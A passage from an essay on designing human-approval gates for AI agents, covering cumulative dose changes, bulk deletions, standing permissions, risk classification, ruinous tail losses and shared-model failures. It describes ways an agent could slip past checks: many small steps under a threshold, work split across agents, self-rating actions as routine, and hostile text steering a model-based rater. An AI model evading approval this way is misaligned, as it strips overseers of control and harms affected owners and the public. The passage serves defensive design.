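An agent that lowers the chlorine dose by 0.05 milligrams per litre 20 times has lowered it by a full milligram, although each step looks too small to need approval. The gate should compare each new value with the last one a person approved.

Bulk work needs similar treatment. Suppose each customer record costs $20 to restore and a whole deletion job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken. Approving one deletion by phone saves a cent on average. Approving the job pays once it covers more than 6,000 records, because 0.001 × 0.5 × $20 × 6,000 is $60. *L* should therefore be the loss from everything an agent can do before a person next checks its work. Something outside the agent has to keep the running total, which should cover all the owner's agents. Otherwise, ten agents could each delete 5,000 records without needing approval.

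Standing permissions create the same problem. AWS advises tying each one to a specific command, form of request or resource, and never issuing one that approves all future actions of a given type. Tracking totals and narrowing permissions still won't catch harm that depends on a combination of different actions.

### Who classifies the actions

An agent that rated the risk of its own actions could avoid approval by calling them all routine. Having another language model rate them isn't safe if it reads the same material, because hostile text could lead it to mark a request as low-risk, as AWS points out. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the decision, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that sells agent software, also propose fixed rules outside the agent's reasoning that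 can require human approval.

Fixed rules depend on the judgment of the people who write them. The same deletion command is harmless on a test volume and disastrous on a live one, so a rule has to cover the target as well as the command. AWS would also consider unusual timing or frequency. Even then, people disagree about how to rate actions. Waghmare and Sufi found that only half of the reviewed ratings matched their draft. A team that wants the agent to work quickly has a reason to rate the agent's actions as mild. The staff who would repair the damage seem better placed to set the ratings, although they may be too strict. An action that nobody has rated should wait for a person, and moving an action to a lower tier should need the same approval as the action itself.

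### When the loss is too large for averages

The rule treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200. A large insurer can use this rule, but a company with $1 million in the bank can't, because a single $2 million loss would close it.

Suppose such a company's agent takes 1,000 of these actions a year. Under the rule, the company would choose phone approval, since on-site approval costs $600 per action and saves only $180. Over ten years, the chance of at least one ruinous loss is 63% without approval, 39% with phone approval and 9.5% with on-site approval. No owner should accept any of these risks. For actions that could kill people or destroy the company, approval should only supplement an interlock or an independent backup. If neither is possible, the agent shouldn't have the credential to take them.

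When owners decide which actions need approval, they may also fail to count losses that fall on other people. Much of the harm at PocketOS fell on rental companies that had never chosen to use an agent, and on their customers. A waterworks that counted only its own repair bills would make the same mistake on a larger scale. This is a good reason for regulators to set minimum approval requirements for water and power instead of leaving the decision to each owner.

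Sites that share an agent also share its mistakes. If the same model runs 100 waterworks and misjudges the same storm, the losses happen at the same time, and there are too few technicians and tankers for every site. *L* for a change to that agent is therefore the loss at all 100 sites. The owner can reduce *L* by updating one waterworks first and waiting until it has been through some bad weather before updating the rest.
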